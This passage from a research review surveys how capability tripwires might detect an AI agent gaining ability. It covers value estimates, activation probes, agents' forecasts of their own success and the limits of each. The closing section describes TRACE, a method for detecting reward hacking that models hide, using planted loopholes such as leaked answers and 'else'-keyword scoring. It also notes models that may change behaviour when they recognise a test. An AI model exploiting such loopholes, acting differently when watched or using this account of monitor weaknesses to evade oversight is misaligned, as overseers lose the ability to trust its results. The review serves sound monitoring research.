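The problem is worse for value estimates, because they normally rise as the agent approaches its reward. The parcel robot's estimate should be higher beside the chute than at the loading bay, so an alarm based on the estimate alone would flag every successful trip. TD errors largely avoid this, because an accurate critic's predictions already account for the rise. If the critic is inaccurate, comparing each reading with those from the same stage of normal runs would help.

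In November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to six environments and fifteen detectors. Again, none of them uses Q-values. The best had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the method that had led the first benchmark. But the averages cover only the four faults that the researchers could control in every environment (sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift and stuck controls), so they exclude the two hardest faults from July.

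The new detector uses one model to predict each movement forwards and another to trace it backwards. The researchers recommend a simpler version without the backward model because it had about the same AUROC and reacted sooner. Most of the benefit came from averaging the score over 20 steps. Adjusting for the stage of the run and taking the agent's action into account helped less. A value alarm could also use the averaging and the stage adjustment directly.

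### Doing worse and doing better

All these detectors are meant to flag conditions in which the agent is likely to do worse. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests, the agent's total reward fell as disagreement rose. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the versions of each task in which the trained agent failed. Nasvytis and colleagues graded their noise by how much it reduced an agent's reward, from about 1% to about 50%. A capability tripwire has to detect when the agent is about to do better, and high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector would do that.

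A capability gain may also involve no change in the environment. If overnight training teaches the parcel robot to open doors, the corridor looks and behaves exactly as it did before. A detector that monitors the environment can't detect the change until the robot goes through a door and sees an unfamiliar room. Similarly, in OOD-RL-Bench's stuck-engine test, the best detector responded to the lander's unusual positions rather than to the broken control itself. If developers refit the detector to the retrained robot, the new rooms count as normal and even this late signal disappears. Polynomaly does compare one agent with another, but only by their actions.

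*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) warns that a prediction error alone doesn't show what caused it or whether it matters in practice, and should not be treated as a measure of safety. A value estimate, however, can rise or fall when the environment changes, so it can at least separate expected improvement from expected failure.

The sign of the prediction error matters in *To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which describes a robot arm with a separate value function that stays fixed while the robot works. The function is trained on human demonstrations to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. If the estimate is 60 steps and the robot then works for 10, about 50 should remain. If the new estimate is 58, the robot is 8 steps behind schedule, so it withdraws its arm and tries another approach.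 This raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot, with 20 trials for each real-world result.

The same calculation could serve as a capability tripwire with the sign reversed. If only 20 steps remain after those 10, the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule and may have found a shortcut. But this signal is less reliable than the original. Du and colleagues can trust the earlier estimate because it usually comes from a familiar situation, just before the mistake. After a mistake, even an erratic new estimate tends to reveal that something is wrong. An upward jump is evidence of a capability gain only if the new estimate is right, and critics often overestimate in unfamiliar situations.

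OOD-RL-Bench would be a reasonable place to test such an alarm, because users can add detectors and changes to the environment without altering the core program. Researchers could give the lander a more responsive engine, or open a previously closed safe route to the pad, and see whether its Q-values rise before it benefits from the change. Including the benchmark's existing faults in the test would show how often they cause false alarms.

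## Value signals inside language models

The lunar lander's Q-learning agent computes value estimates by design. Many language models don't output any, because their developers trained them without a critic or discarded the critic before release. For these models, an alarm needs a value estimate recovered from their activations.

### The missing critic

PPO, long the dominant algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, trains a critic alongside the model. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) notes that this critic is about as large as the model, which sharply increases the memory and computing needed. An accurate critic is also hard to get. *GRPO-λ* (2025) explains that the language model is already far better than chance when this training begins, but the critic often starts as a reward model and hasn't yet learned to predict how well this particular model will do.

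GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 each while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. (GRPO also divides these scores by the spread of the rewards.) The average is a value estimate for the prompt, but GRPO makes no estimate for any later point in the answer. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, notes that every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same score, so a decisive step gets no more credit than the filler around it. According to *CATPO* (2026), GRPO was the basis of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model.

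Some recent methods still use critics. *CATPO* also lists VAPO, a 2025 method that brings learned values back, and *Le Critique* (2026) trains value functions that predict, after every token, the reward the finished answer will earn. In 2026, Yunho Choi and colleagues proposed estimating expected reward from the model's own activations during training. These are published research methods, and companies with closed models may do something different. A developer that trains a critic could keep it and run it beside the deployed model, while a developer without one would need a probe for the alarm.

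### A probe trained like a critic

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question. This probability rose when the researchers added relevant source material or a hint to the prompt, as a tripwire signal should. But the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe the way reinforcement learning trains a critic, with a design taken from *The LLM Already Knows* (2025). The probe is a small two-layer network. After each token, it takes the activations at one layer of the language model and outputs a predicted reward, V. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training minimises the squares of these TD errors:

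- during the answer, γ × V(next token) − V(this token), with γ at 0.99999
- at the last token, reward − V(last token)

This objective could smooth out the sudden rises that a tripwire needs to detect. Until the result arrives, the squared TD error is almost exactly the squared change in the estimate. If training adjusts both estimates in each consecutive pair, it can lower the total error by spreading a sudden rise over many tokens. One jump of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the total, while ten steps of 0.04 add only 0.016. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the later estimate as a fixed target. Xu and colleagues judged the value probe mainly on its estimate before the answer begins, so their results do not show whether it preserves sudden jumps.

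Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the activation the probe needs. When they removed the 99% of inputs with the smallest weights, without retraining, the AUROC stayed about the same. This held for models from several developers and for maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons" because their role is analogous to that of the brain's reward system, but the analogy extends only to that role. Each value neuron is a single coordinate in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

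To test whether the model itself depends on these coordinates, the researchers set 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, normally scored 75.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
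| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Factual recall was largely unaffected, so the model had not broken down altogether. Another possibility is that the probe had picked out coordinates with unusually large values, and that zeroing those might do damage whatever they represent. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues zeroed four other kinds of coordinate that earlier research had singled out. The most damaging of these reduced performance by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. Xu and colleagues still call the intervention results preliminary and list large activations and the probe's stability across repeated runs as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, which appears to be unpublished. Even if the result holds, it shows only that mathematical reasoning depends on these coordinates, not that the model consults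 an estimate of its own success.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Before the answer began, a probe on the value neurons predicted success only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52. But question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but that may be too late for an agent that acts as it goes.

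The comparison with length matters because a probe may have learned to recognise hard questions instead of the model's ability to answer them. If training teaches the model to solve a kind of problem it used to fail, the questions still look the same, so such a probe would keep giving low estimates and the alarm would not go off. But either kind of probe could respond to a discovery made during a run, such as a password, because it appears in the text.

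*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats a predictor based on visible features of the prompt, such as its subject and length. It notes that most probing research omits this check. The question text is more predictive in some subjects than in others. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on medical questions, where success depends on whether the model has learned the fact.

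In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) reported one of the highest scores. Before a 4-billion-parameter model wrote any code, a probe predicted whether the code would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. Removing the linear effect of prompt length reduced this to 0.842, and length alone gave 0.657. This is convincing evidence that the probe detects more than prompt length, but the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test whether a classifier that reads the whole task would do as well.

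*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why it is worth comparing probes with predictors that don't use activations. A probe on the model's activations 48 tokens into the reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features. In a further check, however, question features and an ordinary text reader predicted success across questions about as well as the activations did. The activations still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

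The best evidence for real self-knowledge comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe subtracts the average activation before wrong answers from the average before correct ones, then scores each new question by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction. They fitted it to trivia questions, on which classifiers that saw only the question text did slightly better. On new subjects, the probe did better than both those classifiers and the models' stated confidence, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on the locations of cities and 10 to 22 on people's birth years. The text classifiers had evidently learned patterns specific to trivia.

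The same probe performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. This is a serious failure because a tripwire has to work on unfamiliar tasks. Xu and colleagues had more success applying a probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, but its AUROC of 0.692 was only slightly above the 0.661 for question length, and both datasets test mathematics.

Language models may also have a broader value signal that covers many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (ICML 2026) trained models on a maze made of emotionally neutral emoji and compared their activations on rewarded and punished paths. The difference in activations also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, including in models that had never seen the maze. The researchers interpret it as an estimate of how well the model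 is doing relative to its goals. Such a signal would suit a tripwire very well, but the experiments did not involve a capability gain.

### Locating the moment of change

Dopamine neurons signal when a reward is better or worse than expected, much as a TD error does. Xu and colleagues looked for an equivalent in language models. They measured how the model's chance of success changed during an answer by having it finish the answer repeatedly from different points. If three in ten continuations succeed when started just before a paragraph and eight in ten succeed when started just after it, the TD error for that paragraph is +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the activations, and again a small set of coordinates was enough.

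In one of their examples, coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 peaked about 200 tokens into an answer, when the model derived a key result for a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the same coordinate dipped between tokens 300 and 400, where the model made a mistake. The average result is much weaker than these examples suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28 across all layers, after the researchers filtered out changes of 0.3 or less.

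Measurement noise may explain part of the gap. If the chance of success stayed at 50%, about one comparison in ten would show a rise of more than 0.3 by luck with eight continuations from each point, and about one in 400 would with 40 continuations.

The second probe still improved the models' answers. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for what came next and the probe picked one. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for using the model's own probability that a candidate was correct. Raising an alarm is harder because it requires a threshold that works across tasks and stages, while the probe here only had to rank alternatives at the same point in the same problem.

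In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, of whether probes can locate falls in value. They took wrong answers from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled repeated continuations from points along each answer to find the step after which the chance of reaching the right answer stayed at or below 10%. No single probe located this step better than a rule that guessed a late step using only the answer's length. On the larger model, a value probe trained on the continuations' success rates did worse than the rule in all five training runs.

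Predicting the final result went slightly better. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier based on text features such as sentence length and signs of backtracking. On the larger model, the probe also gave 81% of the answers that a single step had ruined at least a 50% chance of being right.

These tests are more systematic than the examples of peaks and dips, and they give reason to doubt that a value probe can reliably detect when an agent's prospects change. Rises may be easier to detect than falls, because a model usually recognises a promising route when it finds one but can make a mistake without noticing, and then it has no reason to lower its value estimate. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for rises.

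### Values that the model does not act on

A probe can also estimate Q-values, one for each available action. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, did this with three models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a simulated online shop, they estimated the value of clicking on each product by running 40 continuations, then trained a probe to pick the better of two products. The probe was right in 80% to 84% of cases. In about half of those, the model itself preferred the worse product.

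An alarm on Q-values might respond to a dangerous option before the agent starts to use it, but it would also respond to options the agent was never going to take. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a model's internal estimate and its behaviour might reveal that the model has recognised a test and changed how it acts. Luo and colleagues' results make such a mismatch hard to interpret, because it was common in models that were simply performing poorly at shopping tasks.

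In the other task, finding a way across a small grid with hidden obstacles, the probe extracted information about good routes rather than the model's expectation of success. Its training labels came from the shortest route on the part of the map revealed so far. It identified the best move in 98% of situations, although the model reached the goal on fewer than 13% of maps. An accurate estimate of the model's chances of success would have been low almost everywhere. Developers who want a value estimate therefore have to train the probe on what the agent achieves, as in the shop task.

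### What the alarm would compute

A monitor for a language-model agent could run the following check after each paragraph of reasoning and before each action:

1. Calculate the value estimate from the activations, and the TD error from that.
2. Compare the TD error with those at the same stage of ordinary runs on similar tasks.
3. Pause the agent if the rise is larger than the threshold.

The comparison is needed because ordinary success can also produce a large rise. If an agent starts with an estimate of 0.3 and completes its task, the estimate must rise by 0.7, and a breakthrough on a math problem may produce most of that rise in one paragraph.

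Developers could also check runs as a group. Suppose the estimates are calibrated at every step and start at 0.3. About 90% of the runs in which the estimate reaches 0.9 should then succeed. Since only 30% of all runs should succeed, the estimate should reach 0.9 in at most a third of all runs. If it reaches 0.9 in half of them, either the agent has become more capable or the probe has become overconfident. This check can't stop an individual run, but it needs no examples of dangerous behaviour.

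A tripwire based on value estimates needs those estimates to be well calibrated, and the evidence on their calibration is limited. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for one on a 14-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25. But if a model gets 90% of its questions right, a probe that always predicts 90% scores 0.09 without distinguishing the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so the reported scores mean little without the models' success rates.

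Retraining the model makes the baseline harder to maintain. Xu and colleagues warn that a probe may need refreshing when the model's behaviour changes substantially. They compared the top 1% of value neurons in a model before and after reinforcement learning, and their reported overlap implies that about 44% were the same. Chance would give 1%, so much of the signal was there before this training, but more than half of the top neurons had changed. A frozen probe might therefore be inaccurate on the retrained model. Refitting it requires fresh results from that model, which would directly show any improvement on the tested tasks. The probe would be more useful during a run, before the result is known.

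The largest model that Xu and colleagues name in their experiments has 14 billion parameters, and their tasks are short ones that a computer can score. An agent trying to get into a server may take thousands of steps with no score until the end. Xu and colleagues also trained their probes on problems that researchers already knew how to score. Their results therefore show that activations can help predict success on familiar kinds of task, but not whether they can do so for something the model has never done. To test this harmlessly, researchers could give an agent a task it normally fails, let it find a new tool partway through that makes the task possible, and see whether its value estimate rises before it first uses the tool.

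## Language-model agents forecasting their own success

A developer who can't read a model's activations can ask the model at any point in a task how likely it is to succeed, and use the answer to trigger the alarm. This works only if the stated probability rises when the model's real chances do. Most research tests whether the forecasts are accurate, which is a slightly different question.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

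Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments with programming tasks. The first used 1,140 short Python problems. The researchers warned models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families that overestimating themselves could lead to a very serious mistake, then asked for the probability that they would solve each problem. The models attempted the problems separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities for problems they could solve than for problems they couldn't.

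To test whether experiencing failure helps, the researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. The model could see its earlier results in the series. It could decline a contract, or accept it and either earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would make an average of 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

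By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even though each could solve only about half of the tasks.

The models' choices were roughly rational given those forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above some cut-off and declined them when it was below, with few exceptions. At a forecast of 75%, the expected gain is 50 cents, so accepting is rational, but if the real chance is 50%, the model gains nothing on average. The cut-offs suggest that the stated probability has some connection with what the model does. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the model wrote its forecast and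 then its decision in a single reply, so it may just have kept them consistent.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 500 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls (commands or pieces of code that the agent runs) for each, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. A cumulative sum would wrongly count such a drift as a series of small gains. But the Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed. This gives some support for an alarm on sudden rises, although these successes involved no new ability.

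### A second agent as forecaster

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs. One agent attempted each repair, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. For the last estimate, the second agent reviewed the finished code. In an adversarial version, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number.

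| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work | Forecast after review | Forecast after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts were also poor at separating good repairs from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. Gemini's forecast before the work was already 99%, so a capability gain could raise it by at most one percentage point.

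The bug hunt lowered the average forecasts by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the reduction was almost the same for working and faulty code, so the forecasts became less inflated but no more informative. For the other two models, the reduction was larger for faulty code (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). The reviewers may have found real flaws, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. A bug hunt also requires finished code, so it happens too late to serve as a tripwire.

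Forecasts mostly fell during the work. Claude's went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its real success rate, and they fell slightly more in runs that succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Forecasts from the Sonnet models in the earlier study had drifted upward, so the direction evidently depends on the model, the task or who does the forecasting. A falling trend can hide a real rise. If a forecast normally falls by 41 points over some stretch and a discovery adds 30, the forecast still falls by 11. The alarm would have to compare the forecast with those from ordinary runs at the same stage.

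### How overconfidence hides a gain

An alarm that triggers when an agent's forecast rises would still work if the agent overestimated its success by a constant amount, but a large overestimate can't stay constant as the agent improves. If an agent succeeds 22% of the time and forecasts 77%, its forecast is 55 points too high. If its success rate rose to 60%, the same error would put its forecast at 115%. The forecast has to flatten out somewhere below 100%, and a gain in ability then has little effect on it.

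Suppose that when the agent's true success rate rises from 22% to 60%, its average forecast rises only from 77% to 80%. An alarm based on forecasts would have to detect that 3-point change. If forecasts for single tasks vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages of two different sets of 100 tasks will differ by at least 3 points about 40% of the time, even if the agent hasn't changed. Counting successes would reveal the improvement, because a rise from 22 to 60 successes in 100 tasks would almost never happen by chance, but by then the agent would have used its new ability dozens of times. Repeating the same tasks would make the averages less noisy, but an alarm during a single run can't use an average, and a threshold low enough to catch a 3-point rise would set it off constantly.

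Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast, from the task description alone, their success at jobs done by typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers then ran up to 32 attempts at each task to measure the true success rate. On TBLite, the easier of two benchmarks, the forecasts were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 (by far the most capable of the three), 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

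Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so comparing the two shows what a capability gain did to the forecast. Adding the reported errors to the success rates gives the approximate forecasts in this table:

| Benchmark | Model | Actual success | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% |
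| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% |

The extra training raised success by 13 points in one case and 10 in the other, while the forecasts fell by about 3 and 7 points. An alarm on rising forecasts would not have gone off in either case. The forecasts had become more accurate, which lowered them by more than the new ability raised them. Better calibration, though normally welcome, can therefore hide a capability gain that happens at the same time.

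Forecasts can be even less accurate on single tasks. On a Terminal-Bench task called token-auth-websocket, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer with a record of forecasts and results can use the past errors to correct new forecasts. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each forecast to odds, raises them to a power and multiplies them by a constant, with both numbers chosen to fit the record. It can work well on average. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, ordinary review forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex had a calibration error of 0.42. This is the average gap between forecast and success rate across bands of similar forecasts. The bug hunt reduced the error to 0.30 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01.

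But those forecasts still had an AUROC of only 0.58. A forecaster that gave 35% for every task would have no calibration error either. As long as the correction keeps forecasts in the same order, it can't improve the AUROC. It also can't separate two situations with the same forecast, such as the two models at 88%.

The hypothetical agent's old forecast of 77% is odds of about 3.3 to 1. Dividing the odds by 12 gives about 0.28 to 1, or 22%, which matches the old record. The new forecast of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which the same correction reduces to 0.33 to 1, or 25%. But the agent now succeeds 60% of the time, so a tripwire based on the corrected forecast would register a rise of about 3 percentage points when the success rate had risen by about 38.

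A steeper correction could turn 77% into 22% and 80% into 60%, if the record supported it. But it would also turn a random 3-point rise into an apparent gain of 38 points, so the alarm would be no better at distinguishing real gains from random changes. As with probes, refitting to new results comes too late, because those results already show the gain.

Training the model to forecast goes further, because it can change which situations get high forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at every step of a simulated household task, the probability that it would finish. The calibration reward for stating a probability *c* was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this reward is highest when the agent states its true chance of success. For example, an agent with a true chance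 of 30% receives an average of 0.79 if it states 30%, but only 0.43 if it states 90%.

The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising, often from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It remained much weaker at telling successful attempts at a task from failed attempts at the same task. A tripwire for discoveries made during a run depends on this skill, because the agent's chance of success changes while the task stays the same.

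Asking an agent about effort as well as confidence may help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and several other qualities. Effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings and usually predicted failure better. An agent that is already sure of success can still expect a task to become easier, so a sudden fall in expected effort might reveal a capability gain when its confidence is too high to rise further. Expected working time is a less promising substitute. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both tended to overestimate how long programming tasks would take them, and more information did not reliably improve their estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about half an hour regardless of the task.

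### Tasks with no record

Recalibration works best on tasks that the agent has already attempted many times, but it matters more for dangerous new abilities. These are likely to involve tasks with few or no past results, so the developer has to use a correction estimated from other data.

Using the forecast error measured on one task to correct forecasts on another can be reasonable when the tasks are similar. GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 points too high on one terminal benchmark and 15 on the other, so a correction from either would have worked quite well for both. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained.

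A correction may also have to carry over from one agent to another, for example after retraining. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a separate program that reads a coding agent's steps and predicts the result. The program was trained on some agents and tested on others. Its errors were usually similar across the new agents, with a median difference of 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. On one set of software repairs, however, predictions of success were about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and predictions of failure were about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. These two errors persisted through every check on that set, but a test on a second benchmark did not confirm them. A developer would not know in advance whether a retrained agent was one of the exceptions.

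Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects they instead tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer over the rest. A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer would therefore predict that it was likely to be right. An agent's forecast might similarly rise because the agent had settled on a plan, whether or not the plan would work.

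The most direct evidence on tasks with no record comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved shapes. They told it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implies it would settle about 54, but it settled nine, or 10%.

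Subtracting 13 points, the correction suggested by GLM-5.2's record on terminal tasks, would still have left an expected success rate of 49%. The model often gave high forecasts because a problem had real structure it could exploit, but it also repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a full proof. An agent planning an unfamiliar break-in could make the same mistake.

The model's forecasts were better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chance of settling each one. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. This estimate of ranking accuracy is rough because there were only nine successes, some with related proofs. It still suggests that developers could compare forecasts within a group of new tasks to decide which to test first, even if they don't know what success rate a forecast of 75%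 corresponds to. They could now use the 87 results to interpret forecasts for further conjectures in the same field, but the results probably wouldn't be reliable for other tasks.

Retraining can also make a model's predictions about itself out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model acted before fine-tuning. If forecasts of success lag in the same way, they will be too low just after a capability gain, when they must rise to trigger the tripwire.

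### Whether newer models forecast better

There is little evidence that models' forecasts of their own success improve steadily as the models become more capable. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with short Python problems, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked the problems more accurately by their chance of success, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. On the long software repairs, reasoning models did no better than others. GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially during the repairs, and it was the weakest model tested on them.

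GLM-5.2's small error in *Blind Spots* is weaker evidence of good self-forecasting than it appears. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most 27 points, and GLM-5.2 overestimated by about half that. Tmax-9B, which had a higher maximum possible overestimate on the same benchmark, also reached about half of it. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B's overestimate was a slightly smaller share of the maximum possible than GLM-5.2's. More capable models may have smaller errors largely because they succeed more often. *Strangers to Themselves* found a similar limit in predictions of behaviour. Frontier models were better at predicting what AI assistants do in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

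Models from late 2026 are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. Calibration errors ranged from 14 points for GPT-6.1 Terra to 55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Recalibration on other tasks from the same benchmark reduced the errors to between 7 and 13 points. Within a family, the nominally stronger model was not always better calibrated. Terra had a much smaller error than Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had a smaller one than Sonnet 5.5.

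The AUROCs of these early forecasts were 0.72 to 0.87, well above those for the 100 code repairs in February. The gap may come more from the tasks than from the models, since a hand wave and a multi-step chore are easier to rank by likelihood of success than two difficult repairs.

Yang and colleagues also tracked how the forecasts changed during each task. All eight models generally became more confident after first seeing an object they needed and less confident after an error message. A forecast can therefore respond to a discovery before the agent has used it. But the models also became more confident after progress they had only imagined, such as eating an aubergine when the task was to eat bread, though the increase was smaller than after real progress. When imagined progress coincided with a change in the list of requirements, predicted completion rose by an average of 31 percentage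 points and forecast accuracy fell by 27. An alarm triggered by such a rise would have detected a mistake by the model rather than a new ability.

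## Detecting shortcuts from how early expected reward rises

A developer can also estimate a model's chance of success without asking it for a forecast, by interrupting its reasoning and scoring the answer it gives at that point. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) uses this to detect reward hacking that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. An honest model should need most of its reasoning to reach the right answer, but a model that has found the answer in its prompt could give it almost immediately.

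### The area under the reward curve

The monitor starts from a finished response and takes four steps:

1. Cut the written reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, insert a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer.
3. Sample several answers and average their rewards, which gives the expected reward at that point.
4. Plot expected reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

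Here are two invented models, with cuts at every quarter and the curve starting at zero:

| Reasoning kept | Honest model | Model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring rewards, adding up the four averages and multiplying by 0.25 gives the area. For the honest model this is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.70) × 0.25, or about 0.31.

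Both models earn 0.9 in the end, so the final reward doesn't distinguish them. An accurate value estimate might not distinguish them either, since it could be about 0.9 from the start for both. TRACE instead measures what the model would earn if it had to stop at a given point.

### Results with planted loopholes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained models to exploit them:

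| | In the prompt | In the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer appears before the question, like a problem number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Coding | A correct solution appears, with an instruction not to use it and to admit it if used | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers trained a Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained the same models without loopholes. They labelled a response as a hack if it earned the reward but failed once they replaced the hint with a wrong one or repaired the scoring.

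A developer would not normally have a clean copy of the model for comparison, so the alarm threshold was the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. Any later response that scored higher counted as a hack. This assumes that the original model was not already using loopholes. If it was, the threshold would be too high and would miss later hacks. The average is also a low threshold for an alarm, because many of the original model's own responses will score above it unless the scores are very skewed.

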